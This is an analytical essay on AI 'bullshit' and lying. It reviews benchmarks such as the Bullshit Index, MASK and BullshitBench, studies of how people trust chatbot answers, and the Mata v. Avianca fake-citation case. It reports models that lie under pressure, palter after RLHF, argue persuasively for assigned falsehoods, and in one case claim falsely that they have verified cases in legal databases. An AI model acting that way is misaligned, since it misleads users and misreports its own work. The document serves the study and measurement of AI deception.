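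Weasel words are the least convincing of the four. The instructions to o3-mini list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as typical signs, but honest speakers also use these words when the evidence is unsettled. In one set of prompts about conspiracy theories, o3-mini found weasel words in 91 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Some of those answers were probably evasive, but others may just have been careful. Training a model to avoid such words could make it more overconfident, which is something people complain about in chatbots.

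### Can we trust the measurements?

The index measures a model's "belief" by asking it a question, so if RLHF changes how the model answers customers, it could also change how the model answers the belief question. When the product table doesn't specify a feature, the model can still only answer "yes" or "no" to the belief question, so the result may reflect what such products usually have. The formula also has no value of *y* for "I don't know", which would be the honest claim in that case.

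Reading beliefs from a model's activations avoids the first difficulty. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) scores how closely a model's internal state matches the truth under a neutral prompt, and how closely its later explanation does. It counts a high first score and a low second score as hypocrisy. But in three models, the first score was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would go on to agree with a mistaken user (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58). We would also need to know whether the internal state is a belief, which depends partly on whether the model uses it.

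*Machine Bullshit* also reports very high indices on BullshitEval, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, and takes them as signs of substantial indifference. I don't think they show this. Here *y* records whether the assistant disclosed a defect, and the researchers used only scenarios in which there was one. A perfect assistant would disclose every defect and have no index at all. Suppose an assistant is at least 97 per cent sure of each of 100 defects and discloses 95 of them. Unless the five it leaves out happen to be the ones it is slightly less sure of, the correlation will be close to zero and the index close to 1. (The correlations printed beside these indices, −0.48 and −0.13, don't fit the formula either. The indices imply −0.048 and −0.013.)

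Measuring the four verbal forms depends on o3-mini's judgment, so Liang and colleagues compared it with the judgments of 1,200 people, ten for each form in each of 30 scenarios. The participants hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

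O3-mini matched the majority of participants in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 per cent of participants agreed with each other. So it is reliable on clear examples, but on the others people disagreed too much to set much of a standard. In a second study, 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning before judging, and 89 to 96 per cent of their judgments agreed with o3-mini's. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

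All the models in the study are now old, and the two that received RLHF were small even for their time. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the index on current models. The closest recent work is *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, by Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026). They gave three newer models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter. The instructions described a bullshitter as a person who speaks with no concern for truth or falsity.

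The models played the first two roles well, answering correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time as truth-tellers and wrongly 96 to 98 per cent of the time as liars. As bullshitters, Gemma was right 11.9 per cent of the time, Qwen 41.2 per cent and GPT-OSS 76.1 per cent, whereas picking at random from the four options would have given about 25 per cent. Gemma must have been sensitive to the truth to avoid it so often, and GPT-OSS mostly answered correctly, so asking a model to be indifferent to the truth evidently doesn't make it indifferent.

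Morales and colleagues expected bullshitters to write the least reasoning before answering, because they don't need to work out the truth. But all three models wrote more as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, and only Qwen wrote significantly more as a bullshitter than as a liar. Some of the extra reasoning was about understanding the role, such as Qwen's reasoning about whether a bullshitter would give the correct answer. The length of a model's reasoning may therefore help to detect when it has been told to be untruthful, but it doesn't separate indifference from lying very well.

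These results also reveal a limit of the Bullshit Index. Lying gives an index near 0 only when there are two possible answers. Suppose that picking an option counts as claiming that it is true and that the other three are false, and that the model believes only the correct answer. GPT-OSS then has an index of about 0.32 as a bullshitter and 0.70 as a liar. The liar scores higher because it has three wrong answers to choose from, so knowing what it believes doesn't tell us which one it will pick.

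### Measuring lies

*The MASK Benchmark*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, also compares beliefs with statements, but it is designed to detect lies. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. For example, the prompt may give the model a fact privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. The researchers separately ask about the same fact without pressure, three times in the same words, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. A language model does the classifying, and it agrees with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time.

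In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of examples and Grok 2 in 63.0 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, which is good evidence that accuracy and honesty are different. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched their classification in 83.6 per cent of cases.

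But MASK can give an indifferent model a very good score. If a model gives a different answer each time, as a chatbot did with the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, MASK records that it has no belief and so can't lie. Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard defines honesty as the share of examples in which a model does not lie, and acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score. About 25 to 35 per cent of responses were evasive or came from models without a clear belief, so a model with an honesty score of 95 per cent might have told the truth in only 60 per cent of examples. The leading scores had reached 95 to 96 per cent by September 2025. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, argues that the leaderboard should instead report how often models are honest.

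It is also unclear whether models pay any attention to the truth when they tell what MASK counts as lies. The scenarios always pressure the model to say something false, so a model that says whatever its role calls for will contradict its beliefs just as a deliberate liar would. Anthropic used MASK scenarios to collect examples of models contradicting themselves, but leaves open whether to call this lying or inconsistency.

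One could separate the two by pairing each prompt with another about the same fact, in which the pressure favours the truth. For example, a press officer might have to deny a real product recall in one prompt and announce it in the other. A model that says what the role calls for each time is indifferent to the truth on this question. A model that tells the truth only when the role calls for it would say the same things, so we would need to know its reasons to distinguish it from the first, as Stokke and Fallis would say. But a model that denied the recall even when its role called for announcing it would clearly be steering away from the truth.

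MASK deliberately leaves out lies of omission, and most other tests don't cover them either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception. All of them tested for made-up content, but only 18 per cent tested for omission. Only three touched on paltering, the use of true but misleading statements, and none focused on it, although paltering did the most harm in Marketplace after RLHF.

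### Style and gullibility

Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *The BS-meter*, tried to detect bullshit from wording alone. They collected 1,000 articles from the journal Nature and had ChatGPT write a fake article for each title. ChatGPT had no experiments to report, so it made up data and filled the gaps with vague scientific language, which fits Frankfurt's idea of talking without knowing what you are talking about. The researchers trained one classifier on word frequencies and another on the contexts in which words appear, and both told the real articles from the fakes without error.

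The combined score runs from 0, for text like Nature's, to 100, for text like ChatGPT's. The researchers tested it on writing and speech from neither source. British party manifestos from 1945 to 2005 scored 49.36 on average, and everyday conversation scored 9.40. Another test used texts associated with what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", meaning jobs that even the people who do them can't justify. These texts, which included corporate mission statements and chief executives' biographies, scored 52.47. Texts associated with more obviously useful work scored 28.87.

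Trevisan and colleagues conclude that politicians talk like ChatGPT and ordinary people like scientists. But a score of 50 means that a text resembles ChatGPT's fake articles and Nature's real ones equally, so the average manifesto is no closer to ChatGPT than to Nature. The fakes were also both made up and written by ChatGPT, so the classifiers could identify them by ChatGPT's style alone. If so, a true finding rewritten by ChatGPT would score high, and a fraudulent paper in Nature's house style would score low. The meter measures style, which may sometimes accompany indifference to truth but isn't the same thing.

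BullshitBench (2026), created by Peter Gostev, tests whether models notice bullshit in a question. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes the second version as 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology and look legitimate, covering software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question, partly recognises the problem, or accepts the nonsense. Across 88 configurations, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48 per cent. All these models have since had successors.

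More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made the results worse in several model families. Arena suggests that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer instead of checking whether the question should be answered.

The judges agree about 80 per cent of the time, and one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest score. The critique *BullshitBench v2* argues that the benchmark measures a particular style of response along with the ability to notice nonsense, because it heavily rewards a clear refusal to engage. A model that spots the problem, explains it politely and then tries to guess what the user meant could lose marks for being helpful.

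BullshitBench mainly tests gullibility. A model that accepts a nonsensical question may have failed to detect the problem, or it may have some internal sign of the problem and answer anyway. Only the second is close to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and we can't tell from the answer alone which occurred. The benchmark also contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Pairing each nonsensical question with a sensible one that sounds just as odd would fix this, because a model could then do well only if its answers depended on whether the question made sense.

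## How readily do people believe fluent text produced without regard for truth?

People, like language models, can accept nonsense that sounds legitimate. Psychologists began measuring this tendency in people several years before ChatGPT appeared, using meaningless sentences. Later experiments used chatbot answers, which are usually clear and plausible even when they are false.

### Meaningless sentences

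For *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) took sentences from two websites that randomly combine impressive words into grammatical sentences. One of the sites uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the bestselling author of *Quantum Healing*. Typical results are "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Because the words are combined at random, these sentences are a very pure case of text produced without regard for truth.

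In the first study, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten of the sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27 per cent of the students gave the sentences an average rating above 3, and 18 per cent gave them an average below 2.

These figures may overstate how impressed the students were. The instructions asked them to think about what each sentence might mean, and people reasonably assume that a researcher who asks this has chosen meaningful sentences. The scale also starts at "not at all profound", so careless answers can only raise the average. Comparisons with other sentences are more informative. In a later study, the meaningless sentences scored 2.72, motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" scored 3.05, and plain facts such as "Newborn babies require constant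 attention" scored 1.44.

People who did better on tests of analytic thinking tended to rate the meaningless sentences as less profound. In the first study, the correlation between these ratings and scores on word problems with tempting wrong answers was −0.33. Analytic people may notice that the sentences are empty, or they may just be less willing to call anything profound. To separate the two explanations, Pennycook and colleagues calculated how much higher each person rated motivational quotations than meaningless sentences. The correlation between this difference and analytic thinking was 0.23 in one study and 0.10 in a larger one, where it was not statistically significant. So analytic thinking may help people detect bullshit, but the ratings also partly measure a general readiness to find things profound.

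Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021), in *You can’t bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, asked whether people who often bullshit are immune to it. The answer depended on how they bullshit. Persuasive bullshitters, who want to impress, tended to mistake superficial profundity for real profundity, according to the University of Waterloo's *Research shows that people who BS are more likely to fall for BS*. Evasive bullshitters, who avoid giving a straight answer, were much better at telling the two apart. Littrell suggests in PsyPost's *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* that evasive bullshitters tend to be more analytical.

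*The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (Littrell, 2026) has since extended this research to the office. In four studies with 1,018 people, participants rated how much business sense they found in statements full of corporate buzzwords, Fortune (2026) reports. Those who were more impressed did significantly worse on a test of workplace decision-making, according to HR Dive. Weaker reasoning could explain both results, so they don't show that a taste for jargon causes bad decisions.

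It is doubtful how far these findings apply to a chatbot's factual errors. Readers can tell that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is empty by asking what it means, but to spot an invented dissertation title, they have to know the right one or look it up. Pennycook and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of bullshit, and that people may detect other kinds by different means. Someone who dismisses the random sentences could still believe in a court case that a chatbot made up. A direct test would ask the same people to rate the profundity of such sentences and to judge a mixture of true and false chatbot answers.

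### What people think a chatbot knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary chatbot answers that were not designed to mislead. They showed 301 US participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities.

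On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions partly explains this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated the models' accuracy here.

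The choice of questions doesn't explain as easily why people were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers could get very little of it from the text, which is the problem DeVilling described.

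In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. People scored 0.54 at judging answers when they read a long explanation and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a few words about the model's confidence.

The researchers also varied how the model expressed its confidence. People trusted an answer least when the model wrote "I am not sure", more when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and most when it wrote "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's real confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding "I am not sure" to every answer would presumably not have this benefit, because it would lower trust in true and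 false answers alike.

However, people can recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. The matched wording did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

### A false answer or no answer

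Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared true and false answers more directly. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a true answer and a deliberately false one to each of 36 questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. Each of 599 participants saw 18 of the questions, each with a true answer, a false answer or, in most groups, occasionally a refusal. Participants rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which were true.

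True answers scored about 0.8 points higher than false ones, roughly 3.9 against 3.1. People noticed a difference, but on average they placed false answers near the middle of the scale instead of rejecting them. They may do worse on obscure subjects, which the researchers left out. Most people know something about health that they can compare with a chatbot's answer, but hardly anyone knows enough to do the same for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

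False answers that researchers ask a model to write may also differ from those it produces by accident. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier study of accidental errors, in which an AI persona made up answers to 52 per cent of the questions it had no information about. Users accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases.

Participants in the 2026 study were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when the system refused two questions out of 18, but made no significant difference when it refused four. Refusals also didn't make people think that the system's other answers were more accurate. If developers use such satisfaction ratings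 in RLHF, they will reward models for guessing instead of declining when they lack information, as the usual tests do.

Warnings seem to help somewhat. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings or web search results helped people distinguish true answers from false ones, and another in which highlighting doubtful passages made people more cautious. The kind of warning probably matters. A notice under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to the true ones, so it doesn't show readers what to check, as a mark on one doubtful date would.

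### An adviser with instructions to mislead

Deliberate persuasion is a harder test of people's judgment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, even a false one. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

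The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The last two rows come from a version in which participants had answered the fifth question correctly, with 95 per cent confidence on average, before the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

| Fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Adviser had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
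|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People clearly learned from the adviser's record when they found out the correct answers. When they didn't, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was not significantly less persuasive than one that had been right every time. Even the participants who did find out learned slowly. After four consecutive errors they had good reason to choose the opposite of what the adviser said, yet 61 per cent of those who were unsure still adopted its answer. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of unsure people would switch by chance.

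These rates don't measure how often people believe a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, because developers don't usually instruct chatbots to argue for falsehoods. The adviser that was right half the time comes closest to being indifferent to truth, since the answer it defended did not depend on which one was correct. Every participant in the first experiment had this kind of adviser in the fifth conversation. It raised their average confidence from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

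All the participants had read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Jones and colleagues didn't compare them with people who hadn't seen this warning, so we can't tell whether it helped. But false answers evidently still often persuaded people who had read it, which is a reason not to expect much from the similar notice in ChatGPT's window.

People were better at resisting falsehoods when they were confident in their own answers. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, on questions they had answered confidently, 84 per cent accepted a true correction and 57 per cent accepted a false one. On questions they were unsure about, the truth of the adviser's answer made no significant difference to whether they accepted it. This is a problem for chatbot users, who mostly ask about things they don't already know.

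Participants who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, resisted best. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, the same trait was not significantly related to how profound people found meaningless sentences. This is some reason to suspect that the two kinds of gullibility are different, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

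### Do the usual cues still work?

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that the methods people normally use to decide whether to believe what they read online don't work for chatbots. One of these methods is judging by style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the knowledge together. A chatbot can produce the language without the knowledge, so its fluency is poor evidence that it is right.

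The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues gives this some support. In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of people when arguing for a true answer, but only 33 per cent when arguing for a false one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. People seem to reveal when they are defending a falsehood, and a model seems to do so less, although the gap between true and false answers did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the human advisers and GPT-5.

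According to Magnus, reputation is also a poor guide to whether to believe a chatbot, because a chatbot can't be an authority. He thinks it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world they talk about. That is too strong, given the evidence that models represent truth internally and, on some subjects, use that representation. But he also points out that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question. A good reputation for answering questions about capitals is little help in judging its answers about dissertations. He adds that the developer may change the chatbot between conversations.

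The same problem affects a sensible method that Magnus calls calibration, which is to test a source on what you already know before trusting it on what you don't. He asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and got a fairly good answer. He then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name, and the answers were often terrible. One named the thesis's proponents as James, Popper and Lewis, which he could reject because it contradicts the thesis's name. A wrong answer that named the right three people would have passed this check.

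Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, draws the stronger conclusion that we cannot gain knowledge by trusting these systems, because they are an unsafe source. Philosophers call a source safe, roughly, if it could not easily have led you to a false belief. But safety, like accuracy, seems to vary by subject, and it is hard for readers to know on which subjects these systems are safe.

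Users say they learn from experience that language models can be wrong. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), some people had expected ChatGPT to be very accurate and grew more cautious after noticing errors, and some checked its answers with a search engine. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82 per cent of participants knew about hallucinations and 68 per cent said they had encountered one. But people can report only the errors they noticed. One participant in the second study hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule out having been affected. The experiments without feedback suggest that this doubt is justified. Their participants often rejected a false answer when they had a confident view of their own, yet they trusted the adviser no less on the next question.

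People can avoid most of these problems by checking another source, but we can learn little from the experiments about how often they do. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, and Steyvers and colleagues told those given short-answer questions not to look up the answers. Both studies therefore measure how well people judge the text alone, and people may do better at home with a search engine.

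Magnus asks why anyone who will consult a traditional source anyway should bother with the chatbot. One reason is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Once a chatbot has named a dissertation, a reader can use a library catalogue to find out in a minute whether it exists. The check has to use a source other than the chatbot. One of the lawyers fined in 2023 for citing invented cases had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It answered that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

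## What happens when people pass on chatbot output unchecked?

If a lawyer believes in a court case that a chatbot made up, the mistake affects only him until he cites the case in a brief. Then his client, his opponent and the judge have to deal with it too. In *Beware of botshit*, the management scholars Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) call hallucinated chatbot content "botshit" when a person uses it uncritically for a task.

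Botshit has to be false, unlike bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. A lawyer who copies ten citations from a chatbot without checking them hasn't produced botshit if all ten turn out to be genuine, even though he would have filed invented ones just as readily. The definition is convenient for an employer who wants to prevent damage, but it means two people can behave identically and only the one unlucky enough to get false output produces botshit.

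Hannigan and colleagues expect people to spread botshit for much the same reasons as bullshit. People are more likely to make things up when others expect them to have an opinion and they don't think anyone will challenge it. A chatbot makes this easier by supplying the opinion.

### Two questions to ask before using an answer

Hannigan and colleagues suggest asking how much the truth of an answer matters for the task, and how easily someone can check it. Combining these two questions gives four modes of working with a chatbot, each with its own main risk. Suppose a law firm uses a chatbot for several parts of preparing a claim for a passenger injured on a flight.

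| Part of the job | Does truth matter much? | Easy to check? | Mode | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting arguments to explore | No | No | Augmented | Ignorance |
| Predicting how a court will treat an untested argument | Yes | No | Authenticated | Miscalibration |
| Finding past cases that support the argument | Yes | Yes | Automated | Routinization |
| Answering routine enquiries about appointments | No | Yes | Autonomous | Black boxing |

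In the augmented mode, the lawyers use the suggestions to start their own thinking and discard most of them. Ignorance here means not knowing what the chatbot is good or bad at, which includes dismissing a good idea because a chatbot produced it.

Nobody can look up how a judge will rule, so in the authenticated mode the lawyers have to weigh the chatbot's prediction against other evidence. They may trust it too much or too little. Hannigan and colleagues recommend recording how often the chatbot's past answers were right.

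In the automated mode, the chatbot does the routine searching and a lawyer looks up each case before filing. After fifty genuine cases in a row, he may stop checking. One remedy is to make him occasionally do the searches by hand, even when he doesn't need to.

In autonomous mode, the chatbot replies to clients by itself and passes harder questions to a person. If nobody at the firm understands how the chatbot works, they may not notice when it starts telling clients how long they have to sue, which matters much more than an appointment time.

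Finding past cases is harder to classify than the table suggests. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists what catches each kind of citation error. A free online lookup shows whether the case exists. Someone has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the lawyer's point, and they currently need a paid service to find out whether a later court overturned it. A lawyer who thinks citations are easy to check may therefore confirm only that the case exists.

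### From a prompt to a fine

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of botshit in court, the lawyers skipped even that. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing.

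According to the judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Schwartz tried ChatGPT because his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used it and thought it was a powerful search engine. His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it agreed without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. In the research prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether such cases existed.

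Schwartz couldn't practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document on 1 March, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of them. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed again.

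One of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins with a claim over one man's death and then discusses another man, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another decision cites itself as a precedent.

Schwartz admitted in late May that the cases came from ChatGPT. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Avianca had spent time and money exposing the fakes, the court had lost time, and Mata may have lost the chance to make arguments based on real cases. Castel also worried that people might one day defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt it was real. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fakes as authorities in their own brief, though they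 soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

Finding precedents belongs to the automated mode, but routinization doesn't explain Schwartz's mistake, because he was using ChatGPT for the first time and misjudged it. Routinization fits LoDuca better, although he had stopped checking the work of a colleague of more than 25 years, not the output of a chatbot. Hannigan and colleagues acknowledge that any of the risks can arise in any mode, so their pairings are best read as advice on where to look first.

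### How often does it happen?

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions worldwide that find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. It had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October.

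In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Many entries record only a warning. Among the lawyers' entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

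The total is still growing, but more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and Charlotin will probably find more decisions from that period, so the recent drop is likely to be smaller than it looks. Judges also rule some time after lawyers file, so the figures lag behind current filings.

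These counts cover only the cases that courts noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings contained an invented case that everyone missed, or how many people used AI without any error. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Even a single fabricated citation can do a lot of damage if the judge doesn't notice it. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case involving fabricated citations, and Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

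Errors outside the courts are harder to count, because fewer people have a reason to look for them. Hannigan and colleagues mention that the consulting firm KPMG complained to the Australian Senate in 2023 about a document, generated by Google's chatbot Bard, that accused companies of involvement in scandals that never happened. *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that uncaught errors have since embarrassed academic researchers, government consultants and journalists. *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping public discussion, contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations, as its author acknowledged in May 2026.

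### Workslop

Most documents that people pass on at work never reach a court or a publisher. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2025) introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. A report can be entirely accurate and still leave the reader to work out what to do, so workslop is closer to Cova's idea of text that promises more than it delivers than it is to botshit.

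BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and 53 per cent admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Respondents estimated that 15.4 per cent of the work they received was workslop, and that each incident took them nearly two hours to deal with. About half thought less of the sender's ability, and 42 per cent found the sender less trustworthy.

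BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. This probably overstates the loss. BetterUp also reports that dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. Somebody had to do that work anyway, so the time lost to the company is closer to 20 minutes, plus whatever time the sender spent with the chatbot. The rest is mostly work that the sender has shifted to a colleague, which is unfair but isn't lost productivity.

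The survey also relied on recipients to judge which documents came from AI. Offices produced plenty of polished, empty reports before ChatGPT, and without data from those years we can't tell how much AI has added. BetterUp also has a stake in the result, since it presents its platform as part of the remedy. Still, the practice is probably common, because more than half of the respondents admitted to sending workslop themselves, which is unflattering to admit.

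### Careless, indifferent or let down

People who pass on false text may have been careless about checking it, may not have cared whether it was true, or may have had good reason to trust it. Only those who didn't care are bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The student in the "bullshit machine" argument, who wants a convincing essay and doesn't mind whether it is right, is a clear example. Someone who means to check a reference and forgets is careless. An employee who quotes a figure from a colleague's report that shows no sign of chatbot use has good reason to trust it, as does someone who reads a fake story in a reputable newspaper.

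When someone first passes on a text unchecked, it is often hard to tell whether they are careless or indifferent to the truth. Their response to a later doubt reveals more. A careless person who learns that a case they cited may not exist will look for it and withdraw the citation if necessary. The news matters to an indifferent person only if it raises the risk of being caught.

By his own account, Schwartz was careless in March. He thought ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere and never imagined that it could make them up, though Castel notes that he may already have looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. By late April he had certainly failed to find it, and he knew that Avianca's lawyers and the court had failed too, yet he prepared the excerpts without mentioning this. He must have cared whether the cases existed, given the trouble he was in. But his conduct was close to bullshit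 in Frankfurt's sense, because whether they existed no longer affected what he put before the court, and he hid his doubts about them.

Castel made a similar distinction in legal terms. He wrote that sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable, but Schwartz had acted in bad faith, because he knew the cases very probably didn't exist and avoided confirming it. This "conscious avoidance" is narrower than indifference, since a bullshitter may never suspect that a claim is false. LoDuca also told an ordinary lie. He asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, but Schwartz was the one on vacation.

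LoDuca's signature in March is harder to classify. He believed the cases were real, and he trusted a colleague he had known for decades. But he also knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court, and he checked only how the document read. Castel held that signing without making any inquiry was bad faith, though a poor inquiry might be an honest failing.

The lawyers pointed to *Braun*, an earlier case in which a junior lawyer had signed a complaint containing a false statement. He had relied on his client's signed confirmation and his firm's files, and the court didn't punish him. Castel replied that nothing had given that lawyer a reason for suspicion. Judges still make such distinctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented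 authorities, but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

The standard for reasonable reliance on a chatbot has also changed since 2023. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a federal appeals court suggested in February 2026 that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of hallucinations, because they have heard so much about them. Another held that the duty to verify applies whatever tool a lawyer uses. That includes research products built for lawyers, which search real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such products hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent.

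People without a lawyer have a better excuse, because they may never have read a court decision and a well-formatted citation gives them no reason for suspicion. Whether the company behind the chatbot should share the blame is a separate legal question.

### Have the rules helped?

American federal courts required people to check their filings long before ChatGPT. Under Rule 11, anyone who files a document, including people representing themselves, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The rule didn't prevent the surge in 2025, but the surge doesn't show that the rule had no effect, because many more people were using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

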